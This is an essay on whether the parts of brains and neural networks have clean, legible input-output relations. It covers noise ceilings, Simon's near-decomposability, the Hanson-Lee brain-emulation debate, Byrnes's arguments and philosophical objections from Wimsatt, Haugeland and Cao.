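# Whether the functional components of neural systems have clean, legible input-output relations

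## What makes an input-output relation clean and legible

Brains and artificial neural networks turn inputs into outputs, and they do it through a great many smaller parts that have inputs and outputs of their own. In some devices the parts are easy to describe. An AND gate on a computer chip has two input wires, A and B, and one output wire, and each wire is either on (1) or off (0). Four rows state everything the gate does:

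| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron, or nerve cell, is harder to describe with a table of inputs and outputs. Relay neurons in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, pass signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, and they can respond to the same signal with either steady firing or bursts. According to *A multi-scale study of thalamic state-dependent responsiveness*, such a cell fires steadily when experimenters hold its membrane at about −65 millivolts and in bursts at about −75 millivolts. *Noise Normalizes Firing Output of Mouse Lateral Geniculate Nucleus Neurons* explains that the firing pattern depends on the cell's recent voltage history. A shortage of acetylcholine, as in sleep, also favours bursts.

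It is an open question whether neural systems work through parts whose outputs depend reliably on a few identifiable inputs, in a way that a person can write down briefly. The answer matters for whole-brain emulation, which is the attempt to reproduce a brain's internal dynamics in a computer, and for attempts to explain AI models by the circuits inside them.

### Components and what goes into them

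Neurons act on one another at synapses, junctions where one cell typically releases a chemical that nudges the voltage of the next. If enough of these signals arrive together, the receiving cell emits a spike, a voltage pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre to further synapses. A neuromodulator, such as acetylcholine or dopamine, is a chemical that changes how neurons respond to these signals. Specific groups of neurons release it across wide areas, and its effects usually last longer than those of an ordinary synaptic signal.

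Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe (2025), in *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, sorted the effects of neuromodulators on neurons into two kinds. They took 30 voltage traces from published figures, covering seven types of neuron and five neuromodulators, and fitted a simple neuron model to each condition. Some neuromodulators "switched" a cell from one firing pattern to another, and others "scaled" an existing pattern. Thirty traces are weak evidence for a general law, but the distinction is useful because scaling adds only one multiplier to a description of the cell, while switching requires a second description.

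Artificial networks consist of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and activation, and can run the same input twice and get the same result, apart from rounding. The parts are reliable, but the networks are still hard to understand, partly because the unit may be the wrong part to look at. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that meaningful features do not line up perfectly with units, and a network can even hold more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations (superposition).

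A component is any part that someone chooses to treat as having its own inputs and outputs, such as a synapse, a neuron, a circuit, a brain region, a network unit, or a direction in a network's activity. Its declared inputs are the ones listed in a description of it. Anything else that affects the output is a hidden input, or a hidden state if it sits inside the component and carries over from earlier. If a description of the relay neuron lists only the spikes arriving from the eye, then acetylcholine is a hidden input and the neuron's recent voltage is a hidden state.

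### Measuring the two properties

A component is clean if its output varies little when its declared inputs stay fixed. The natural test is repetition: present the same input many times and see how much the output still moves. Suppose that a neuron's output, over a varied set of inputs, has a variance of 10, and that holding the declared inputs fixed leaves a variance of 3. The law of total variance, with X for the declared inputs and Y for the output, splits the total exactly:

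Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

10 = 7 + 3

If 7 of the 10 units of variance in a component's responses repeat whenever the inputs repeat, a model that uses only those inputs can explain at most 7 of the 10, so the noise ceiling is 70%. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, call the repeatable part signal power and the rest noise power, and they note that even an exact copy of a neuron could not predict 100% of its responses. Brain imaging uses the same idea, with a small block of tissue containing very many neurons as the component. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* defines explainable variance as the fraction of variance that is consistent across repetitions of a stimulus.

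The ceiling depends on the set of inputs and on averaging. A more varied set of inputs would raise the input-driven variance above 7 and leave the leftover variance at roughly 3, so the neuron would look cleaner without having changed. If an experimenter averages ten independent repeats, the leftover variance shrinks from 3 to 0.3 and the ceiling for the averaged response rises to 7 out of 7.3, or 96%. That is a fair target for a model of the average, but it indicates little about the neuron's response on any one occasion, which is what the next neuron receives.

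A relation is legible if a short description that a person can follow accurately captures the reproducible part of the response. If a simple model of the same neuron captures 5 of the 7 units of reproducible variance, it scores 5/7, or 71%. Measured against all 10 units of variance, it would score only 50%, and a reader given only that figure couldn't tell whether the model was poor or the cell was noisy. Schoppe and colleagues give this ambiguity as the reason for correcting raw scores, since a correlation of 0.5 can come from an excellent model of noisy data or a rather poor model of data with little noise.

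In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice while showing them tens of thousands of natural images. They repeated 500 test images ten times each to measure the explainable variance. A model with one linear filter followed by a simple nonlinear step, which is about as short a description as possible, captured 31% of that variance. A four-layer artificial network captured 73%. The team then simplified the network and fitted a separate "minimodel" to each neuron, with 16 shared image filters feeding about 32 second-stage filters on average. These minimodels still captured 71%.

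A cell's legibility depends on both its input-output relation and the description used, and what counts as a short description is partly a matter of taste. A person can recognise edge and spot detectors among 16 filters, but it is less clear that the same person can follow 32 combinations of them. The sample also makes neurons look somewhat more legible than they are overall, because Du and colleagues kept only the 14,504 neurons, out of 29,608, that responded reliably to the test images.

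An input-output relation can be clean without being legible, or legible without being clean. A lookup table with 20 on/off inputs has 1,048,576 rows. If a coin toss permanently sets the output in each row, the relation is clean because the same input always gives the same output, but almost certainly no description much shorter than the table reproduces it. If a component's output is instead a straight-line function of one input plus a lot of noise, the relation is legible, but even the best description can't predict the output well.

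### Noise and hidden inputs look alike

The 3 units of leftover variance in the example could come from genuine randomness, such as the chance opening of a channel in the membrane, or equally from something orderly that nobody recorded. An exclusive-or gate illustrates the second possibility. Its output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If wire B flips at random and only wire A is recorded, the output looks like a coin toss and the noise ceiling is zero. If wire B is recorded as well, the ceiling rises to 100%, even though the gate is the same.

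The effect is milder in the cortex. Sooriyaarachchi, Zhan and Baker (2025), in *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex*, analysed 154 neurons in anaesthetised cats that saw the same natural image sequences 20 times. They scored each neuron's variability from 0 (every repeat alike) to 1 (no consistency at all). The average was 0.73, but two neurons recorded at the same time could score 0.31 and 0.87. The team then added electrical signals from nearby tissue, which track the overall state of the cortex, to its model's inputs. This significantly improved the model's predictions, most of all for the more variable neurons, so some of the apparent noise was shared with the surrounding tissue. The result doesn't identify the cause, because the signals from nearby tissue themselves come mostly from other neurons.

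Without such extra recordings, separating the two sources requires assumptions. The traditional method averages a neuron's spikes over repeated trials, treats the average as its true firing rate and attributes all remaining variation to irregular spiking. Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025) show in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* that this method always overstates the irregularity if the underlying rate changes from trial to trial. Their own method does better on simulated spike trains, but it has to assume that the rate changes smoothly and that the timing of each spike depends only on the rate and the time since the last spike.

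Declaring more inputs can make a component cleaner but less legible. Suppose that measuring the chemical state around the example neuron accounts for 2 of the leftover 3. The noise ceiling rises from 70% to 90%. The simple model still captures 5, now out of a reproducible 9, so legibility falls from 71% to 56% until somebody finds a longer description that includes the chemistry. A description that declared every molecule would leave hardly any noise but would be useless to a human reader. Any claim that neural components are clean should therefore come with a list of the inputs it counts, and the claim is more interesting if that list is short.

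### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic explanation of why short lists can suffice in a system where every part affects some other part. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each component behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. During that slow second phase, one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens, because by then a room is affected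 only by its neighbour's average temperature. In the matrix of heat flows between cubicles, the large numbers are all in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or small.

Near-decomposability lets a description of a component list a few inputs instead of thousands. Over short periods, the description can leave out most of the system. Over longer periods, it can replace the rest of the system with a summary, such as a room's mean temperature or, perhaps, the level of a neuromodulator in a patch of brain. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems have this property but that many natural ones do. He also noted that complex systems without it may escape human observation and understanding, which would make nearly decomposable systems seem more common than they are.

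He noticed himself that brains add a complication. Nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so the "rooms" of a brain need not be compact lumps of tissue. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, calls near-decomposability the fundamental assumption of those sciences and argues that they should give it up, partly because functional and physical parts need not match one to one. A single function may be spread over many places, and a single place may serve several functions. A messy neuron therefore does not show that the brain lacks clean components, since the investigator may have divided the brain in the wrong places. But if defenders of clean components can always propose a new division, no finding will count against their claim, so it is reasonable to ask them to specify the division in advance.

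### Four claims that often run together

People who say that the brain's parts are simple, or that they are not, may have any of these in mind:

1. Single cells have clean input-output relations.
2. Circuits have clean input-output relations.
3. Only the useful part of a component's relation needs to be simple.
4. People can understand the relation.

The economist Robin Hanson mostly defends the claim about cells. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that because brain cells evolved to process signals, they should have much simplified descriptions as signal processors. But clean cells would not guarantee clean circuits. If two NOR gates each feed the other (a NOR gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0), they form a latch, the basic one-bit memory of digital electronics. When both outside inputs are 0, the latch's output depends on the last pulse it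 received, so the pair has a hidden state even though each gate is clean. A circuit can also be much cleaner than its cells. If 100 neurons carry the same signal, each with independent noise of variance 3, their average has a noise variance of only 0.03.

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the useful part of what a neural circuit does must be simple enough for a person to understand and write as ordinary code. A circuit may generate a rhythm through a horribly complicated mechanism, for example, but a programmer can produce a rhythm in one line of code. Byrnes grants that a neuron may have dozens of "side-channel" input-output relations besides its main one, and that evolution probably exploits some of them. He is much less confident that instincts are simple. He imagines an inborn response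 that helped in 500 situations ancestral humans typically met and hurt in another 499. Evolution would favour this response even though it would have no tidy specification.

Human understanding is a separate requirement, and it comes in levels. To describe them, He and colleagues borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate it with a cash register. A person may know that the machine adds, that it adds decimal digits from the right and carries, or which gears or transistors do the carrying. It is possible to understand any one of these without understanding the others. Emulating a brain by copying its parts would require parts with a manageable set of inputs, but would not strictly require anyone to understand what the copied circuits are for. Explaining an AI model through its circuits, however, is useful only if somebody can follow the explanation.

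### Prediction and intervention

A description of a component can score highly on recorded data and still be wrong about inputs the recording doesn't include. Suppose wires A and B carry the same value throughout a recording, so that only the first and last rows of the opening table occur. An AND gate fits the data perfectly, but so does an OR gate, which gives 1 when either input is 1, and so does a plain wire from A to the output. To tell the three apart, someone has to intervene and set the wires to different values. With A at 1 and B at 0, the AND gate gives 0, while the OR gate and the plain wire give 1. With A at 0 and B at 1, the OR gate gives 1 and the plain wire gives 0.

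The same thing happens with realistic neuron models. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) started from the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the squid's giant nerve fibre, in which three hidden "gates" control the flow of current. They trained models on simulated current and voltage alone, then checked whether the gates could be read off the models' internal states. With three internal dimensions, the readout explained over 99% of the gates' variance on new runs of familiar stimulus patterns, but only 38% on unfamiliar kinds of pattern. Using six dimensions raised the second figure to 84%. Even where a readout tracked the fastest gate almost perfectly, the model's implied speed of change for that gate agreed poorly with the true equations.

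A wrong model can even have lower prediction error than the true one. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares forecasts made from past neural activity alone in a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit is known. Without its sensory input, the true circuit decays to rest, and a baseline that predicts no change has lower error. In the simulations of *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026), only a nonlinear model trained on data from interventions recovered the true hidden trajectory. For a real brain, that means stimulating or silencing the component and checking whether the description still holds.

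## The argument that signal processors must decouple from their own physics

Robin Hanson argued in a January 2011 reply to the technology writer Timothy Lee that there is a general reason to expect simple descriptions of brain cells to survive such tests. Hanson had predicted on the EconTalk podcast that within a few decades people would scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. Lee saw no reason to think this would ever be possible.

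### Hanson's reasoning

The reasoning on Overcoming Bias goes roughly like this:

1. A signal processor is a system whose job is to maintain an intended relation between particular inputs and outputs.
2. Every known signal processor is a physical object with vastly more degrees of freedom (independent ways for its state to vary) than its signals have. A wire that carries one bit also has a temperature, a shape and countless jostling atoms.
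3. If all those other variables leaked into the signals, the intended relation would break down. A working signal processor must therefore keep the coupling between its signals and the rest of its physics to a minimum.
4. Natural selection shaped brains over millions of years to process signals, so brains must have this isolation too.
5. To emulate a brain, it is enough to find its signal dimensions (the variables that carry information the brain uses) and reproduce the mappings between them accurately enough. Brain cells process signals themselves, so each type of cell should have a much simpler description as a signal processor than as a piece of chemistry.

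The isolation has to be strict if many physical variables can leak into a component's output. Suppose the output is a signal with variance 1 plus leakage from a million independent variables, each also with variance 1. If each variable leaks in with strength c, the noise variance is 1,000,000 × c². At c = 0.01, the noise variance is 100 times the signal variance. Reducing it to 1% of the signal variance requires c = 0.0001. Hanson allows for exceptions, since some signal processing needs random numbers, which a processor can get by coupling to almost any fluctuating physical variable, but he considers this rare.

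However, the arithmetic applies only to variables that fluctuate. The body keeps the brain close to 37°C, so a neuron can depend heavily on temperature without corrupting its signals. This barely weakens Hanson's case, because an emulation can assume 37°C. His case would be weaker if cells relied on stable quirks of their own material, as a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in the 1990s did. An emulation would then need separate measurements of each cell's quirks as well as a description of each cell type.

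As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who had artificial ears at the time. These devices ignore most of the ear's physics and still perform most of its practical functions. He also noted that brains keep working after a knock on the head, or when full of odd chemicals, including drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals across synapses). People on moderate doses can still do most of what most jobs require. Hanson was predicting machines that could replace human workers in most of the economy, and he thought the equivalent of a mildly drugged brain would be good enough for that.

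The knock on the head fits his argument well, because it moves tissue around without carrying any information the brain uses. The drugs fit less well, because a neurotransmitter is a signal, and a drug that interferes with it alters that signal. If people still function, the brain as a whole must tolerate errors in its signals. That tolerance would help an approximate emulation, but it isn't evidence that the brain is isolated from irrelevant physics. By contrast, in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, Steven Byrnes stresses that psychedelics, tiny molecules that happen to bind to a common type of receptor, cause "seismic shifts" in perception and belief. An emulation that left out those receptors would miss this large effect.

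### Lee's objections and Hanson's replies

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee argued that one computer can emulate another only because human designers wrote a specification of which details matter. An emulator reproduces only the mathematical model in the specification, and a good one behaves exactly like the original for as long as it runs. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so anyone who models it has to guess which details matter and will always leave something out. Lee expected the resulting small errors in each neuron model to compound, as they do in weather forecasts.

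Hanson replied that natural selection did design the brain, under enormous pressure for it to perform particular functions. Nothing selected the weather to process signals, so it has no isolated signals to find. This is a reason to think a small set of important variables exists, but it doesn't show which variables they are. Lee's point about guesswork stands until experiments identify them for each cell type.

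Whether small errors snowball depends on whether the system corrects them. Suppose that each step of a simulation multiplies the existing error by g and adds a fresh error ε:

e(t + 1) = g × e(t) + ε

Suppose each step of a computation multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error ε. If the error starts at zero and g is 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε. If g is 1.1, it passes 100,000ε within 100 steps. Digital chips keep g near zero because each gate turns a slightly weak 1 back into a full 1. Nobody has a single value of g for the brain, which probably corrects some errors and amplifies others.

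Growing errors also matter less if the goal is to build a working brain rather than to predict what a particular brain will do. Two runs of the same living brain would presumably diverge too. One of Lee's readers, Vilhelm S, didn't mind if a copy chose a different breakfast three months later. Similarly, a weather model that can't predict next month's storms still produces realistic storms. Errors would still matter if they caused a seizure in the simulated brain.

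Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, complained that Hanson had changed his claim. On the podcast, Hanson had talked of "porting" a brain to a computer without understanding how it works, but he now said that somebody must first identify its signal dimensions. Hanson kept using the word, and Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, quotes him on porting the software in a specific human brain to new hardware. Lee also thought that artificial ears were a poor example. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, and they used that knowledge to build the devices without scanning anyone's ear. They have no comparable knowledge of what the brain's internal parts are for.

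Hanson answered that the only understanding of the brain anyone needs is a decent signal-processing model of each cell type, and that pretty good models of some types already existed. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, who had spent 15 years studying ion channels in single neurons, called it absurd to expect a model of the whole brain soon. Researchers didn't know how the subtypes of neuron fire in a living animal, and nearly all of their data came from cultures or slices of tissue. In reply, the commenter was offered a guest post and told that "soon" meant within a century or so.

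Lee's other example was protein folding. Biologists know which building blocks make up a protein and a good deal about the chemistry between them, but Lee doubted that computers would predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. His reason was that computer scientists believe the general problem is NP-hard, which means that its worst cases probably need impractical amounts of computing. Since 2020, however, DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many natural proteins with close to experimental accuracy. Readers of Lee's post had already pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and that folding a real protein doesn't involve solving them.

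Hanson's own answer was that proteins, like the weather, aren't signal processors. A more direct answer is that if every cell has a compact model, the computation needed to simulate a brain step by step grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, connections and time steps. That may be a huge amount, but it doesn't grow exponentially, as it can for NP-hard problems. The dispute is therefore about whether the compact models exist.

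Lee's best objection, which doesn't depend on his examples, is that natural selection doesn't select for mathematical tractability. A commenter on Hanson's post added that engineers divide their designs into clearly defined layers because they have to understand the designs and explain them to one another. Evolution doesn't depend on anyone understanding its results, so even after signals are isolated from the rest of the physics, there may still be far too many for a person to follow. Hanson admitted that he didn't know how many signal dimensions a brain has. A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms. If only one in a billion mattered to the cell's signals, describing those signals would still take 100,000 variables, far too many to be legible.

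The physicist Richard Jones made a similar argument in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on Soft Machines, that because brains evolved, they have no clean digital layer separating the computation from the physics. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Jones's further claim that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. He replies that the same reasoning would apply to bones and lungs, which also consist of molecules, yet engineers have often built working replacements for organs without modelling them molecule by molecule. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because an artificial hip has to reproduce only a handful of variables to bear weight and swivel, while a piece of cortex could need thousands.

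### Isolation from heat and isolation between signals

Even if neurons do shut out nearly all irrelevant physics, their signals could still be thoroughly mixed with one another. An encryption chip works the same when it is slightly warm, slightly cold or knocked, but its designers made every output bit depend on every bit of the input and the key, so that flipping one input bit flips about half of the output bits. The list of declared inputs for any single output bit would therefore have to include every input and key bit.

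The chip meets Hanson's definition of a signal processor and is very well isolated from stray physics. His premises limit how much signals couple to everything else, but not how much they couple to each other. Coupling among signals may not matter for emulation, because a copy of every gate reproduces it, but it matters a great deal for working out what one block of the chip contributes.

A reliable whole doesn't need reliable parts. In the eighteenth century the clockmaker John Harrison built pendulums from alternating rods of brass and steel. Both metals lengthen when warm, but he arranged the rods so that the brass raised the weight about as far as the steel lowered it, and the clock kept good time in summer and winter. Natural selection acts on how well the whole animal does, so it can favour parts whose errors cancel as well as parts that make no errors. Hanson's step from reliable brains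 to simple cells therefore needs separate support.

One of his commenters argued that if everything in an organism depended on everything else, natural selection would struggle to remove a defect or add a trait without spoiling something. Evolution should therefore favour fairly independent parts, because they make further evolution easier. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias had the impression that biological systems are much less strictly modular than engineered ones. Both could be right, but neither said how independent the parts would be.

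Another objection in the same comments is to the definition itself. An eye or an ear plausibly exists to maintain a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, whereas thinking seems to exist to choose whatever outputs work well in the environment the animal is probably in. For example, a driver who learns that a bridge has closed will turn left tomorrow at the junction where she turned right today. The reply was that the only known way to choose outputs this way is to collect signals, infer the environment from them and calculate useful actions, and that all of this is signal processing.

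The reply works if the definition includes memory. A system that learns can follow fixed rules even though its responses change:

output = f(input, memory)

new memory = g(input, memory)

If f and g stay the same, the system is maintaining a relation after all, and it has to protect both its memory and its signals from stray physics. But a description that lists only the present input will make the driver look unreliable, because her memory of the bridge is a hidden state. To get a clean relation, the description has to include her memory too, and human memory is very large.

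### Byrnes's claim about useful functions

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the cells being simple. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he expects the brain to do some useful things in ways that are, for practical purposes, inscrutable. He still thinks the useful part of what a circuit does must be simple, because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit helps an animal, it should be possible to explain how in terms of those regularities.

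He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses the model to choose rewarding actions. He expects anything that helps it do this to make its searches smarter or its predictions more accurate, in a way a person can understand. He makes an exception for the brainstem and hypothalamus because he sees them as the source of evolved instincts, which needn't have any tidy purpose.

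The exception leads Byrnes to conclude that the key principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons, a conclusion he admits is weird. Any detail of the worm might be a side effect of something else or an adaptation to an event that happens once every five generations, and nobody would know which. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology. Byrnes later clarified that he was comparing an explanation of particular behaviours with an explanation of every way in which a nervous system serves survival and reproduction. That makes the comparison less surprising, because explaining particular behaviours is a much narrower task. A complete account of the human brain would be harder than either.

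Byrnes expects neurons to have side-channels besides their main input-output relation, which creates a problem for Hanson's argument. If something tugs on a dendrite, one of the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, the dendrite acts as a spring. Once an animal's survival depends on the tug, the tug is a signal, and selection will protect it rather than suppress it. Byrnes expects evolution to have drawn glia, the brain's other main class of cells, into the brain's computations in the same opportunistic way. Hanson can still say that the cell isolates its signals from everything else, but there are now more signals to find, some of them in places where few people would look.

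### Two mathematical examples

Byrnes expected inscrutable mechanisms partly because of Thompson's chip and partly because very simple rules in mathematics had produced patterns that nobody could explain. Mathematicians have since proved the results he gave as examples.

One example concerned Turing machines, minimal computer programs that move along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. The busy beaver number Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that any n-state machine can leave on a blank tape before it halts. When Byrnes wrote, nobody knew Σ(5), because nobody could show that certain five-state machines run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-checked proof from 2024 that Σ(5) is 4,098. General methods dealt with all but 13 of the 181,385,789 machines the proof covers, and those 13 needed individual proofs.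 One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

Every five-state machine therefore has an explanation, though a few of the explanations are long and specific to one machine. Six-state machines may be harder to explain. The behaviour of one of them, Antihydra, reduces to a simple process that starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The machine halts only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The estimated probability of that is below 1 in 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but as of 2025 nobody had proved that the machine never halts.

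Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Every calculation had agreed with it, but nobody knew why. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

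The proof was about 17 million lines of code, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) calls it "basically incomprehensible". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, on 25 November. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps without a full proof.

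These results barely weaken Byrnes's argument. He had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis had an explanation, and he said that nothing important in his argument depended on programs that are impossible to explain. But the Riemann proof shows that an explanation can be available before anyone can follow it. The cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days also suggests that the first explanation found can be much longer than the shortest one, so a neural circuit that looks inscrutable may have a better description that no one has found yet.

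### Algorithms that store facts

Byrnes's later post argues more broadly that the brain is a machine that runs an algorithm. About 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system, most of them in the retina, deal directly with physical inputs and outputs. In principle, he argues, the other 99.8% could be replaced by a fast enough computer connected to the remaining neurons by radio, and with the right program the person would be just as competent as before. A computer could not replace a spleen or a lung in this way, because those organs do physical and chemical work. When a commenter objected that evolved brains differ from designed machines in this respect, Byrnes answered, much as Hanson had answered Lee, that the eye works by the same principles of optics as a camera even though nobody planned it.

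Another commenter complained that this comes close to restating a standard idea in computer science, that a general-purpose computer can carry out any information processing. The complaint is fair as far as clean components are concerned. Byrnes's thought experiment requires only that some suitable program exists, however long it is and however tangled the parts of the brain it replaces.

Length matters because some mappings are useful mainly for the number of facts they store. Regularities in the world may explain why people have grammar, but they don't explain why a dog is called "dog". Picking out one of 40,000 meanings takes about 15 bits, so a vocabulary of 40,000 words contains around 600,000 bits, most of which no short rule can supply. Faces, routes and other people's habits add many more. One of Hanson's commenters reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation, arguing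 that fully general methods are so inefficient that the brain must be a collection of many specialised techniques, some inherited and many more learned.

Byrnes could reply that the useful part is the procedure that learns the words, which may be quite short. That would fit his picture of the neocortex. But then his claim that the useful part "cannot be that complicated" applies to the learning procedure and not to the circuit it produces. The procedure may be enough for building a machine that learns as people do, but copying a particular brain requires its contents as well. Explaining a trained AI model also takes more than the training procedure, which can fit on a page but doesn't show how the finished network recognises a dog.

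## Arguments that evolution and metabolism tie the parts together

Hanson and Byrnes both expect natural selection to leave brains with parts whose functions we could describe separately, however messy the parts are inside. Several philosophers of biology and mind expect the opposite. They argue that evolution reuses whatever is already there, so one physical process ends up doing several jobs and sharing them with other processes.

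### Boundaries that don't line up

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gave an early version of this view. *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* credits him with bringing Simon's near-decomposability into philosophical discussions of complexity. Simon had remarked that someone who believes in principle that wholes reduce to their parts may still have to treat them as wholes in practice. In *Complexity and Organization*, Wimsatt (1974) notes that philosophers used to dismiss such practical difficulties, and argues that these difficulties are worth reconsidering.

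His idea of interactional complexity starts from the fact that scientists divide the same object in different ways. An anatomist divides a brain into regions and cells, while a biochemist divides it into chains of reactions. The boundaries that different sciences draw mostly coincide in a lump of granite but cut across one another in a fruit fly. A system is interactionally complex to the extent that causes cross these boundaries, so that nobody can predict what one set of parts will do without bringing in parts from another. For example, if a neuron's spikes vary with local blood flow as well as with the spikes it receives, an electrical description is not enough to predict them, and the description has to include blood vessels.

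Wimsatt later called the extreme case, in which no scale or point of view is the natural one, a "causal thicket", and he thought neurophysiology was mostly thicket. But interactional complexity comes in degrees, and how much of it matters depends on how much error an investigator will accept. Researchers would have to measure it in brains before they could use it as evidence against clean components there.

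Generative entrenchment, another of Wimsatt's ideas, helps explain how parts might become so interdependent. A feature is entrenched to the extent that features appearing later in development or evolution depend on it. Suppose a mutation in some part has a 90% chance of leaving any one dependent feature working. Two dependent features would both survive 81% of the time, but 50 would all survive only about 0.5% of the time. Selection will then tend to preserve the old part while new features are added around it, and each addition that relies on the part entrenches it further.

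Entrenchment makes a brain hard to redesign, but it could make some parts easier to describe. A part that can't change without disrupting many others will tend to work the same way in many cells and species. The spike is a plausible example, since equations of the form Hodgkin and Huxley used for a squid nerve also apply to mammalian neurons, with different parameters. But entrenchment makes it less likely that each part has only one job.

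### Where one component ends and another begins

The philosopher John Haugeland raised the more basic question of when to count something as a component. *Haugeland on Systems*, a blog post by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, sets out Haugeland's definitions. A component is a relatively self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the relevant interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple". Reliability is close to what a clean relation requires, and simplicity to what a legible one requires, so Haugeland's components must have roughly clean and legible relations.

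Haugeland's *Mind embodied and embedded* argues against Descartes's picture of the mind as a self-standing thing. If the mind and the body were two components, the nerves between them would have to be an interface. In the version printed in *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland suggests that these nerves instead carry a great deal of interaction without any simple, well-defined structure, which would make mind and body "a single closely-knit unity". If the nerves to a hand carried standard commands such as "close the fist", a surgeon could in principle connect them to somebody else's hand. The swap would fail if each pattern of pulses worked only with the particular muscles and finger lengths of one hand.

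However, a connection can carry a lot of traffic and still be well structured. A fibre-optic cable carries billions of bits per second, yet anyone can replace the computer at either end with another that follows the same protocol. The optic nerve, with about a million fibres, could likewise be a clean interface if each fibre followed a stable rule, though it would be hard to summarise. Haugeland's conclusion therefore requires that there be no protocol, and high bandwidth alone doesn't show that.

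Aizawa objects that the definitions exclude systems that biologists recognise. Textbooks describe a muscular system, but the muscles that turn the eye have no interface with those of the calf. In the comments, Marcin Miłkowski replied that a shared function doesn't make a system either, since his two mobile phones have the same function but aren't one system. Gualtiero Piccinini recommended a test from the philosopher Carl Craver, which counts something as part of a mechanism if changing it changes the whole and changing the whole changes it. Experimenters can apply this test, but it doesn't pick out clean parts, because a neuron soaked in its neighbours' chemicals would pass.

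A spike arriving at a synapse looks much like one of Haugeland's interfaces, because it is brief, all-or-none and tied to a definite place. Whether a neuron is one of his components depends on how much else passes into and out of the cell.

### What passes between cells besides spikes

The philosopher Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) challenges the idea that the same kind of mental state could occur in systems made of very different materials. Hilary Putnam thought in 1967 that this was overwhelmingly probable. Cao replies that a function limits what can perform it, and that the more functions a part has, the tighter the limits become. For example, there is plausibly no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does, even though being greyish-pink is not one of the brain's functions.

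Nitric oxide is a gas whose small molecules diffuse through tissue without a synapse. It affects how synapses change and where neurons place their receptors. Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that blood vessels and glia also release it and take it up. Cao also cites experiments in which astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly controlled startle responses in fruit flies.

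The molecule ATP is an even better example of a part with several jobs. It is the main energy carrier in cells, but it also carries signals between astrocytes. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and seems to be a main cause of the pressure to sleep. Neurons also use ATP to make another molecule that can, in less than a second, change how a cell responds to its next input. Cao concludes that the brain's metabolism and its information processing are inseparable.

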